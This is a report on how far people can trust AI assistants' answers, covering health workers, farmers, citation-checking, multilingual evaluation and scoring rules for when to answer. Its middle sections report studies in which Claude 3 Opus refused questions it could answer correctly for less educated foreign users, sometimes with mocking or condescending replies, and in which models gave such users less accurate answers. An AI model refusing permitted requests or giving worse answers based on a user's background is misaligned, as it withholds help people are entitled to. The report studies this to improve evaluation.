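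When the app's explanations contradicted what they expected, the workers began to doubt their own knowledge of jaundice rather than the app. They also used that knowledge to justify its results. The "baby" was a doll and the app had no working AI model, but one worker said the app had detected jaundice because the doll looked cranky. Someone with relevant training may therefore be less likely to notice a wrong answer than her training suggests, because she looks for reasons why the AI is right.

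The app marked the parts of the image that had supposedly led to its result. Only one of the 35 workers could effectively use the colour scale that explained these marks, and some thought the marked areas were the parts of the body with jaundice. The explanations still increased the workers' trust. An assistant that gives a reason for "five days" could similarly increase a user's trust, even if the user can't judge the reason.

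These were interviews about a mock-up, and people may behave differently with a sick child in front of them. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* reports earlier findings that health workers saw diagnostic apps as empowering but worried about errors and about who would be held responsible for them. Still, the belief that machines don't make mistakes fits what happened in Rajasthan, where ASHAs stopped checking the bot's answers and said they would lean towards it over a nurse.

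*How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?* (Vota, 2025) describes a study in which health workers watched a video of an app diagnosing pneumonia. Twelve said that if the app gave a wrong diagnosis, they would run it again two or three times. This is a crude version of the detectors that ask a model the same question repeatedly. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time, repeating the question will only make the user more confident in it.

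### Farmers and the people they tell

Farmers may trust AI advice more if a person has checked it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which an AI system drafts advice on crops and an agricultural adviser verifies it. In a survey of 36 farmers, respondents strongly agreed that knowing about this check increased their trust. The paper concludes that purely automated advice is less credible than expert-verified advice. The survey can't show that, because it asked farmers whether they agreed with a statement and did not compare their reactions to verified and unverified advice. But the farmers' preference is sensible, and the service's button for calling the adviser gives them a second source.

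Wrong advice can also reach people who never used the assistant. Collis and colleagues report that farmers interviewed about the AIEP services said they often passed on what they had heard to other farmers. Neighbours are among the few sources a farmer with no internet can consult, but a neighbour's advice on when to plant may have come from the same service.

### Whether people open the sources

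Many assistants now cite web pages, which should make their answers easier to check. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which people who clicked on the links in an answer were more accurate and better at deciding when to rely on it. But few people clicked, and those who did may already have been more careful, so persuading others to click might help less than these results suggest.

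Degachi and colleagues tested whether an assistant's manner could encourage people to check its answers. In an online experiment, 57 participants searched for health information with one of two assistants, which differed in warmth and formality. The assistant's manner influenced how often participants used the source pages, and its effect on checking depended on their health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information. The groups were small, so the result is only weak evidence about how to design assistants. Simple warnings look less promising, since an earlier experiment they cite found that disclaimers about an assistant's limitations did not change users' trust.

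Less checking doesn't always lead to more mistakes. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study in which ChatGPT users found correct answers faster and more often than Google users, while relying less on primary sources. If the assistant is usually right, a person who skips the sources may lose little on average, though they are worse off when it is wrong.

People with low health literacy may also gain less from links. Degachi and colleagues cite research showing that such people use medical websites less and trust health information from blogs and social media more. A link doesn't help the health worker because her phone plan doesn't cover browsing. An assistant could quote the relevant passage in its message instead, but she would have to trust that the quotation was real.

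### Whether a model gives some users worse answers

Two people can ask the same question in the same language and get different answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models respond differently to people with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. They put a short invented biography before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. The multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA and from SciQ, a set of school science questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3-8B.

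One biography describes Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another is in the voice of Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, has had little schooling, speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" and likes fishing and old cars. Others describe a poorly educated Texan and an Indian astrophysicist whose English is imperfect.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and non-native speakers. The pattern was weaker on SciQ, where GPT-4's drop in accuracy for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

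A further experiment, designed to isolate the effect of education, kept the hobbies and other details the same within each pair of biographies. Its results were more mixed.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
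| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 hardly changed. Claude lost about 4 points on SciQ for a less educated American and 1 point for an educated Iranian, but 26 points for a less educated Iranian, far more than the other two losses combined. Llama did almost as badly on SciQ for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the cause was probably the extra text in the prompt rather than who the user was. Every biography raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA.

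### Refusing to answer

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions asked without a biography. It refused between 3% and 4% of the questions from educated foreigners and less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the questions from any group.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted refusals as failures when they calculated accuracy, so some of Claude's drop in accuracy comes from unanswered questions rather than wrong answers. Refusals could explain the whole 26-point drop only if Claude refused users with that biography far more often than users with similar ones. But in many of the refusals, Claude withheld an answer that it gave correctly to other users.

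Claude declined to answer some questions about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia. When a user asked when ovulation usually occurs, it replied that the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. A village health worker might well ask an assistant such a question because she is embarrassed to ask a doctor. In other replies, Claude said that a question was too technical for someone from a small village and that it did not want to mislead them. This caution was misplaced because the risk of a wrong answer depends on the model's knowledge, and Claude had the knowledge to answer correctly.

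Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English.

### How realistic the biographies are

Role-play may be another cause. In one reply, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", as if it were the villager. The prompt was only a biography followed by a question, so the model may sometimes have treated the biography as a character to play, and some of its wrong answers may have been guesses at what a man with little schooling would say. This confusion would be less likely in an ordinary conversation, where it is clear who is asking. But role-play can't explain every case, since in other replies Claude addressed the user and gave their background as the reason for not answering.

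Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves like this and that the generated biographies may exaggerate the effect. They also asked all the questions in English. Someone with little schooling who writes fluent Swahili gives the model quite different signals from those in Alexei's broken English, so the results may not apply to such users.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) revealed a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, and collected more than ten million responses. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler signals, and the choice of signal could change which differences appeared. They did not test education, but their results are a reason to treat the figures for Claude as closer to an upper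 limit than a typical case.

### Evidence from newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024. Later studies have examined parts of the question but have not repeated the test on newer models.

The closest study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user said he was Black, White or Singaporean, and in others he used African American or Singaporean English without saying who he was. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White, while Qwen refused no users in any condition.

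Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that the user's biography mattered most and that dialect made little difference without it, although they conclude that dialect gets users past the model's safety behaviour. Gemma evaded the request 116 times when the user wrote in African American English and 95 times when he used standard English and gave no biography, compared with 630 times when he said he was Black. Nearly all of these replies were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals. The study did not test education or check whether the completions were true.

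Personal details can reduce accuracy in newer models too. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that adding a user profile lowered accuracy on mathematics and knowledge tests by up to 4.3%. OpenAI's models were among the least affected. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), a small language model played a user who did not know the answer and kept questioning a larger model until the simulated user judged that it had learned the answer. These simulated users were about 10.5% less accurate, on average, when the larger model had access to their history. Neither result shows that less educated people lose more accuracy than others, but both concern people who ask because they don't know the answer.

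Banyas and colleagues asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented Americans. The facts were broadly similar from person to person, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical, though the least consistent model scored only 0.67. Different facts can all be true, so the similarity score does not measure who gets more errors.

Weak English can affect an answer even if the user reveals nothing else. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models writing requests that differed in fluency but not in meaning. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary produced weaker text. For each aspect of fluency that mattered, a one-point improvement on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The effect is small and concerns writing quality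 rather than truth.

Outright refusals seem to have become rare, at least on medical questions. In *HealMed*'s tests, GPT-4o declined 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined none in Swahili, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none in any of the nine languages. The tests compared languages rather than users and did not include Claude, so they don't show whether Anthropic has fixed the behaviour Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

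The artificial biographies may be more realistic for services that people like the health worker use. Developers often begin every conversation with hidden instructions, which might state that the users are village health workers with little training. The model then receives an explicit description of the user each time, even if she never mentions herself. Weeber and colleagues cite research that found more bias when a description of the user appeared in such instructions than in the user's own message. A developer could test for this by running the same questions with and without the description, in the users' language, and counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

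## When an assistant should answer and when it should say it does not know

Suppose the health worker's assistant is 60% confident that a course of zinc lasts ten to fourteen days. It could give that answer, say it doesn't know, or tell her to start the tablets and ask the nurse before she stops. The best choice for her depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and what she would do without an answer. But how an assistant responds depends on how developers train and test it, and most tests reward answering even when the answer is unlikely to be right.

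### The incentive to guess

OpenAI's 2025 paper on why language models hallucinate traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one from the others. The paper shows that, after this stage, the share of such facts the model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appear only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In a language with little text, more facts probably appear only once or not at all.

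Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but if a test gives no credit for that reply, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful. More knowledge doesn't remove it either. OpenAI points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could know.

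"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that all but WildBench grade answers as simply right or wrong. WildBench has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing an invented fact. Developers want good results on these tests, so the paper argues that adding a few tests for hallucination will not be enough.

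Asking a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always work. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of their team, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Confidence targets

The paper proposes that tests take points off for errors and state the penalty in the question. Some exams for people already do this, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* points from answering. This is more than zero only if

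*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target *t*, the tester sets *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*). A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% needs 3, and a target of 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but by its own formula 2 points correspond to a target of 67%.)

An open rubric is a grading rule that the model can read before it answers. The next table shows why this matters, using an imaginary model that is given 100 questions. The model is 95% confident on 40 of them, 80% confident on 30 and 30% confident on the other 30, and its answers are correct at those rates.

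| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 71 | 29 | **71** | 42 | −190 |
| The 70 it is surest of | 62 | 8 | 62 | **54** | −10 |
| The 40 it is surest of | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | **20** |

Each penalty favours a different number of answers. If the penalty is secret, one could argue that the grading was unfair to either a cautious model or a bold one. If the question states the penalty, a single model can score best under all three penalties by changing how often it answers. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions under several penalties and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

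The paper recommends adding confidence targets to well-known tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes, because developers already compete on them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has taken a small step in this direction. It runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and gives models the option to decline.

But users don't state a target. A model could follow the instruction "answer only if you are more than 90% confident" perfectly and still guess when the health worker types a plain question in Swahili. The developer of her service could state a target in the assistant's hidden instructions, but would first have to choose one.

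### How AA-Omniscience penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience*, also by Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 English questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty, so this is not an open rubric. A model that answered only when it was at least 80% sure would be following the prompt sensibly, but its caution would lower its score.

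The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined. This is different from the share of answers that are wrong. The table combines results from the test's launch in November 2025 with those from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use a year later. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores, and all are rounded.

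| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *November 2025* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| *Late 2026* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

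When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The paper suggests that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. Models would then gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right was above one in three, which would encourage many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. That would be a poor incentive for an assistant whose users can't check its answers. The change is also less necessary now, because a model that declined everything would be far behind the best newer models.

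Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but Gemini 4 Carbon gave only about a fifth as many wrong answers. Other models have combined wide knowledge with frequent guessing. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was only 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrong.

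A low hallucination rate can be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than GPT-5, but more of its answers were wrong than right. In September 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers and declined to answer nearly all the other questions.

In the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a model's score can also fall when the model learns more. The ranking gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Suppose a model with Fable 5.1's results learned the answer to one in ten of the questions it had left unanswered. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, because the same errors would make up a larger share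 of the questions it didn't answer correctly. That would subtract 0.11 points. The overall score would fall slightly even though the model made no new mistakes, a fault the net score doesn't have.

### A threshold for users who cannot check

A test penalizes every error equally, but the same error can harm one user far more than another. The rule below extends the confidence target to users who differ in their ability to check answers. It is this report's own illustration, not a published method.

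Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user. An error she doesn't notice costs *h*, and one she notices costs *c*, mostly in lost time. Her detection probability is *d*, so a wrong answer costs her on average

*L* = (1 − *d*)*h* + *dc*

If the assistant declines, she turns to her fallback, which is worth *a*. An answer with confidence *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is better than declining if it exceeds *a*, which means that the assistant should answer when

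*p* > (*a* + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

When *a* is zero, this is OpenAI's rule with *L* as the penalty. The table gives the threshold for four users when the loss from a noticed error is 0.2. The loss from an unnoticed error is four times the value of a correct answer in one column and equal to that value in the other.

| User | *d* | *a* | Threshold if *h* = 4 | Threshold if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
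| Can usually check, has a fallback | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Cannot check, has no fallback | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cannot check, has a fallback | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Can usually check, has no fallback | 0.8 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The user with neither advantage needs a higher threshold than the user with both when errors are very harmful (0.80 instead of 0.74) and a lower one when errors are mild (0.50 instead of 0.63). Her low chance of detecting an error raises the threshold, and her lack of a fallback lowers it. With these values, the two effects cancel out when *h* is 2.2.

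If the zinc question belongs in the mild column, an assistant that is 60% confident should answer the health worker but not the better-placed user. If the question were about the dose of a dangerous medicine, the assistant should give neither a figure at that confidence.

An assistant should be most cautious with users who have another source of help but no reason to use it, such as a health worker who could ask the nurse tomorrow. A midwife who has no books but would recognise most wrong doses can benefit from an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right, because she will usually reject a wrong one.

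These figures leave out that a user who notices an error can often still turn to her fallback. If she then gets its full value, the thresholds for the user with both advantages fall to 0.68 and 0.48. Being unable to check would then call for a lower threshold only if the harm from an unnoticed error were less than about 0.9. So the argument for answering isolated users more freely is sound for mild errors, but it is uncertain how mild they have to be.

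Declining to answer can also do harm, because the health worker may then act on her memory and make the same mistake. Suppose her memory is right with probability *m*, and its errors do as much harm as the assistant's. Then *a* = *m* − (1 − *m*)*L*, which is negative if her memory is poor and errors are harmful. Putting this into the formula gives a threshold of *m*, whatever the values of *h* and *d*. If she will act either way, she is better off with any answer that is more likely to be right than her memory. For example, if her memory is right half the time, an answer with a 60% chance of being right helps her even when the medicine is dangerous, although a better reply might persuade her to wait.

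A developer can use the same values to choose between models. For a user who can't check answers and has no fallback, Gemini 4 Carbon would be better than Fable 5.1 if an error did more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For a user whose fallback is worth 0.5, Carbon would be better even if errors did no harm, because she could look elsewhere for the answers it withheld. These comparisons count partial answers as no answer and use English questions, so a developer would need to repeat them in the language of the service.

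### Between an answer and silence

An assistant can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask the user a question, so the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, as OpenAI's paper concedes. *AA-Omniscience* has a category for partial answers, but it gives them no more credit than declining to answer. One of its questions asks for the heat content of a type of coal, which is 24.8 million BTU per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partial and adds nothing to the net score, though it would be close enough for many purposes.

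A test could instead score each reply by what the user would probably do after reading it. The table applies this to the zinc question.

| Reply | What the health worker would probably do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten to fourteen days." | Give the full course | 1 |
| "Five days." | Stop early | −*h* |
| "I think it's five days." | Probably stop early | Close to −*h* |
| "I don't know." | Use her fallback | *a* |
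| "Ask a nurse." | Ask, and wait for a reply | The value of the nurse's answer times the chance of getting it |
| "Start today, but ask the nurse before you stop." | Start the course and decide later | Close to 1 if she reaches the nurse in time |

By this method, a hedge earns credit only if it changes what people do. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more often than they did in English, so the same hedge could deserve different scores in different languages. AA-Omniscience's example of a "not attempted" reply offers two names, one of them wrong. If a user with no other source picked one at random, the reply would be worth (1 − *h*)/2 to her on average, which is −1.5 when *h* is 4.

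A safe first step is useful when the doubtful detail doesn't matter yet. The first five days of zinc are the same whether the course lasts five days or fourteen, so the assistant can tell the health worker to start treatment even if it doesn't know when she should stop. If such a reply is worth *b*, then *b* replaces *a* in the formula, because the reply is now the alternative to a full answer. With *b* = 0.7, the threshold for telling her a number of days rises from 0.50 to 0.85 when *h* is 1, and from 0.80 to 0.94 when *h* is 4. The assistant can be much stricter about details because withholding them no longer leaves her with nothing. This doesn't work when the doubtful detail is the whole answer, as when a pupil asks for the capital of a country.

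The assistant can also suggest a way to check its answer, such as comparing it with the leaflet in the packet. If that raised the health worker's probability of detecting an error from 0 to 0.8, the threshold for answering her when an error would be very harmful would fall from 0.80 to 0.49. The suggestion lowers the threshold only if she can follow it, so a link to a web page she can't open would not change it.

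The value of a referral depends on the help it leads to. The nurses supporting ASHABot gave a joint answer to only 19 of the 264 questions the bot could not answer. Even if all 19 answers were perfect, forwarding a question was worth on average about 7% as much as a correct answer, and less if the nurses' answers came too late. In a district where nurses reply within the hour, a referral could be worth almost as much as a correct answer.

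Existing tests offer parts of such a scoring system. HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians, including criteria on emergency referrals. A legal test by the company Harvey is stricter and gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion, according to Artificial Analysis. A test for users who can't check answers could combine these by giving credit for each useful piece of advice, but no credit for a reply with a false detail that would lead the user to do something harmful. A model then couldn't improve its score by adding "ask a nurse" to every reply, because a health worker who reads "five days" will probably stop on day five anyway.

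Someone has to judge what users would do, and a language model may judge this poorly. Community health workers could rate a sample of replies, or researchers could show the replies to users and record their decisions, as Rathi and colleagues did with hedges.

### When the assistant does not know the user's situation

An assistant rarely knows how likely a user is to notice an error, what she would do without an answer, or how much harm an error would do. OpenAI's paper describes a similar difficulty in setting penalties for errors in tests. Ideally the penalties would reflect real harm, but that depends on the problem, the application and the users. The paper therefore proposes explicit targets, even if they are somewhat arbitrary or random.

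An assistant can often estimate the harm of a wrong answer from the question itself, since a wrong dose is usually worse than a wrong date. This estimate may be enough to avoid the worst mistakes. If the assistant applied the better-placed user's threshold of 0.63 to the isolated user, whose own threshold for mild errors is 0.50, each answer it wrongly withheld would have been worth at most 0.26 to her. Underestimating the harm is worse. If the assistant is 60% confident and treats a very harmful error as a mild one, it will answer, and each such answer will leave the isolated user worse off by 1.0 on average.

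When a user can either check an answer or turn to a fallback, but not both, the assistant needs to know which, as well as how harmful an error would be. If errors are very harmful, the threshold for answering is 0.90 for someone who has a fallback but can't check, and 0.49 for someone who can check but has no fallback. The assistant could ask, "Is there anyone you can reach about this today?" This adds one more message, which is reasonable for a medical question but tiresome for one about a football score.

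Developers can better estimate these values, at least as averages. A service for health workers can survey its users about what they turn to when the assistant doesn't answer. It can also estimate how likely users are to notice an error by planting known errors in a training exercise and counting how many they catch. The developer can then tell the assistant which sources its users can reach.

It would be risky to let the assistant guess from a user's education or nationality whether they can check its answers. Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users more often, even on questions it could answer correctly. Someone's schooling is also little guide to whether they can reach a nurse by phone to check an answer. Even a user who can't check may need the assistant to answer more readily.

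To test whether models use such information well, a tester could ask the same question in several situations, for example when the user has a manual at hand or when the user has no other source and must decide tonight, and vary how harmful an error would be. A model that always became more cautious with isolated users would fail, because it should answer them more readily when an error would do little harm. The tester could also publish the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers at several confidence targets, so that each service could apply its own values for *h*, *d* and *a*.

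All of these rules depend on the model's confidence being accurate, which is less likely in languages it handles poorly. If only 60% of the Swahili answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, each one leaves an isolated user worse off by 1.0 on average when *h* is 4, even though the model's confidence meets her threshold of 0.80.

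## How to combine languages and users into one score

The five models in the UNESCO climate study averaged 88.6% accuracy in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A developer choosing between models usually wants one number instead of five. The table shows some reasonable ways to calculate it from these figures. Here *u* is the accuracy in a language, *n* the number of people who speak it, *m* the number who currently use the assistant in it, and *k* the number of languages.

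| Method | Formula | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Σ*u* / *k* | Every language equally | 83.1% |
| Weighted by speakers | Σ*nu* / Σ*n* | Every speaker equally | 86.0% |
| Weighted by current users | Σ*mu* / Σ*m* | Every current user equally | 88.3% |
| Atkinson average, ε = 2 | [Σ*u*^(1 − ε) / *k*]^(1 / (1 − ε)) | Every language, but low scores more | 83.0% |
| Worst language | min *u* | Only the language with the lowest score | 78.3% |

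The speaker numbers are rough and include second-language speakers: 1.5 billion for English, 600 million for Hindi, 280 million for Bengali, 240 million for Urdu and 100 million for Swahili. The user numbers are invented, with 96% of users writing in English and 1% in each of the other languages.

An average that counts every language equally gives a language with ten thousand speakers the same weight as English. The average also depends on which languages the tester includes. The models did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese as in English, so adding those three would raise the average to about 85% with no change in the models' answers.

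Weighting each language by its number of speakers counts people instead of languages, but it counts bilingual people twice. Speaker estimates can also vary widely. Those for Swahili range from under 100 million to over 200 million, though doubling the figure used here would lower the score only to 85.7%.

Weighting by current users suits a company that wants to know how well the assistant serves its customers, but it leaves out people who stopped using the assistant because its answers were bad. Suppose 900 people use an assistant in English and 100 in Swahili, with the accuracies above. The score is 87.6%. If half of the Swahili users give up because of bad answers, the score rises to 88.1%.

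The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced his family of averages in 1970 to compare distributions of income. The tester picks ε, which sets how much extra weight low scores get. At zero the result is the ordinary average, and as ε grows it approaches the worst score. At exactly 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. With ε = 2, an extra point of accuracy in Swahili counts about 1.3 times as much as one in English, because (88.6 / 78.3)² is 1.28. This extra weight is too small to change the score much here. With a wider gap, such as 95% in one language and 35% in another, the ordinary average would be 65% and the Atkinson average 51%.

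### Between counting speakers and counting languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, joined the first two methods in one formula. They divide a system's performance in each language by the best possible performance, which gives its utility *u*. They then weight each language by its share of demand,

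*n*^τ / Σ*n*^τ

and add up the weighted utilities. The exponent τ (tau) slides between two views of what matters. At 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers, and at 0 every language has the same demand. The next table shows the weights for the five languages in the climate study.

| | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Swahili | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 55% | 22% | 10% | 9% | 4% | 86.0% |
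| τ = 0.4 | 33% | 23% | 17% | 16% | 11% | 84.3% |
| τ = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 83.1% |

The three scores are close together, but they give developers very different incentives. At τ = 1, raising English accuracy by one point improves the score more than raising Swahili accuracy by ten. At τ = 0.4, the ten-point gain in Swahili improves the score more than three times as much as the one-point gain in English.

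Blasi and colleagues used the exponent to ask which languages researchers should work on next. An exponent of 1, which weights languages by their number of speakers, favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current systems already serve fairly well. Values near zero favour small and often endangered languages such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. The right value can't be derived from the formula itself.

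When nobody knows the best possible performance on a task, Blasi and colleagues calculate utility by dividing each language's score by the score in the best language. On the climate questions, that would give English a utility of 1 and hide its 11.4% error rate. For factual questions, it is safer to divide by 100%.

### When no model is best in every language

*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) starts with a researcher whose model A beats model B in ten languages, loses to it in three and ties in two, then sets out several principles for deciding which model is better.

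If model A did at least as well as model B in every language, which economists call Pareto dominance, the choice would be easy. Otherwise, the researcher can take a utilitarian view and pick the model with the higher average, or take an egalitarian view and insist on equal accuracy across languages. But equal accuracy can mean choosing a model that is worse for nearly everyone. Choudhury and Deshpande prefer a rule, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, that picks the model with the highest score in its worst language. If two models tie there, the researcher compares their second-worst languages, and so on.

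They found that most researchers claimed Pareto dominance when they could and otherwise used a plain average without justifying it. They had not come across any work that used a weighted average, presumably because weights are hard to determine and defend.

Uncertainty about the weights is an argument for the worst-language rule. A tester who doesn't know the right weights may want a choice that holds up under any of them. The least favourable weights put everything on the language where the model does worst, so the safest model is the one with the highest worst-language score. Choudhury and Deshpande show that caution and fairness lead to the same rule. The argument is less convincing if the tester can rule out extreme weights, as most testers could.

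They applied the rule to published results for several early models. Two tasks show how well and how badly it can work.

| Task | XLM-R: average | XLM-R: worst language | MMTE: average | MMTE: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The worst-language rule picks MMTE for both tasks. On parts of speech, this lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the worst-language score by 27, which looks worthwhile. On names, it lowers the average by seven points and raises the worst-language score only from 1.3 to 3.9, which is still very low. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to look at such outliers first and decide whether to include them, since the test in that language may be unreliable.

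They also apply fairness to each language rather than to its speakers. They concede that a system's true value lies in its usefulness to people, but argue that existing tests can't measure this usefulness.

### Measuring inequality between languages

A tester can also report inequality as a separate number. In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) did this for English and 22 official languages of India. They reported the speaker-weighted score of Blasi and colleagues alongside the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Here it is half the average difference in score between two randomly drawn languages, divided by the average score. A Gini coefficient of 0 means all languages score the same, and one close to 1 means a single language has nearly all of the total score. A third measure combined performance with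 speed and memory use, since many people have only cheap devices.

The models differed in average performance, but their Gini coefficients were nearly the same. On finding names, for example, the averages of three models ranged from 68.0 to 77.7, while their Gini coefficients were all 0.59 or 0.60. Khanuja and colleagues took this as a sign that better averages mostly benefit languages on which models already do well.

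Missing tests may explain more of the high Gini coefficient. Only four of the 23 languages had a question-answering test. If the other 19 count as zero and a model does equally well in the four, its coefficient is 1 − 4/23, or 0.83, which is what all three models got. In that case, improving the models could not have changed the number much.

*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to 6,671 languages and scored untested ones as zero. For finding names in text, the best systems scored 0.4489 when languages were weighted by speakers and 0.0067 when every language counted equally, since only 60 languages had results. *GlobalBench* ranks languages by how poorly technology serves them, using τ = 0.4, and gives people a reason to build tests by crediting researchers who contribute either a better system or a test for a new language. But the ranking put Portuguese among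 the most under-served languages, along with Punjabi and Wu Chinese, because widely used tests had left it out. Scoring an untested language as zero hides the fact that nobody knows whether its speakers are getting good answers or terrible ones.

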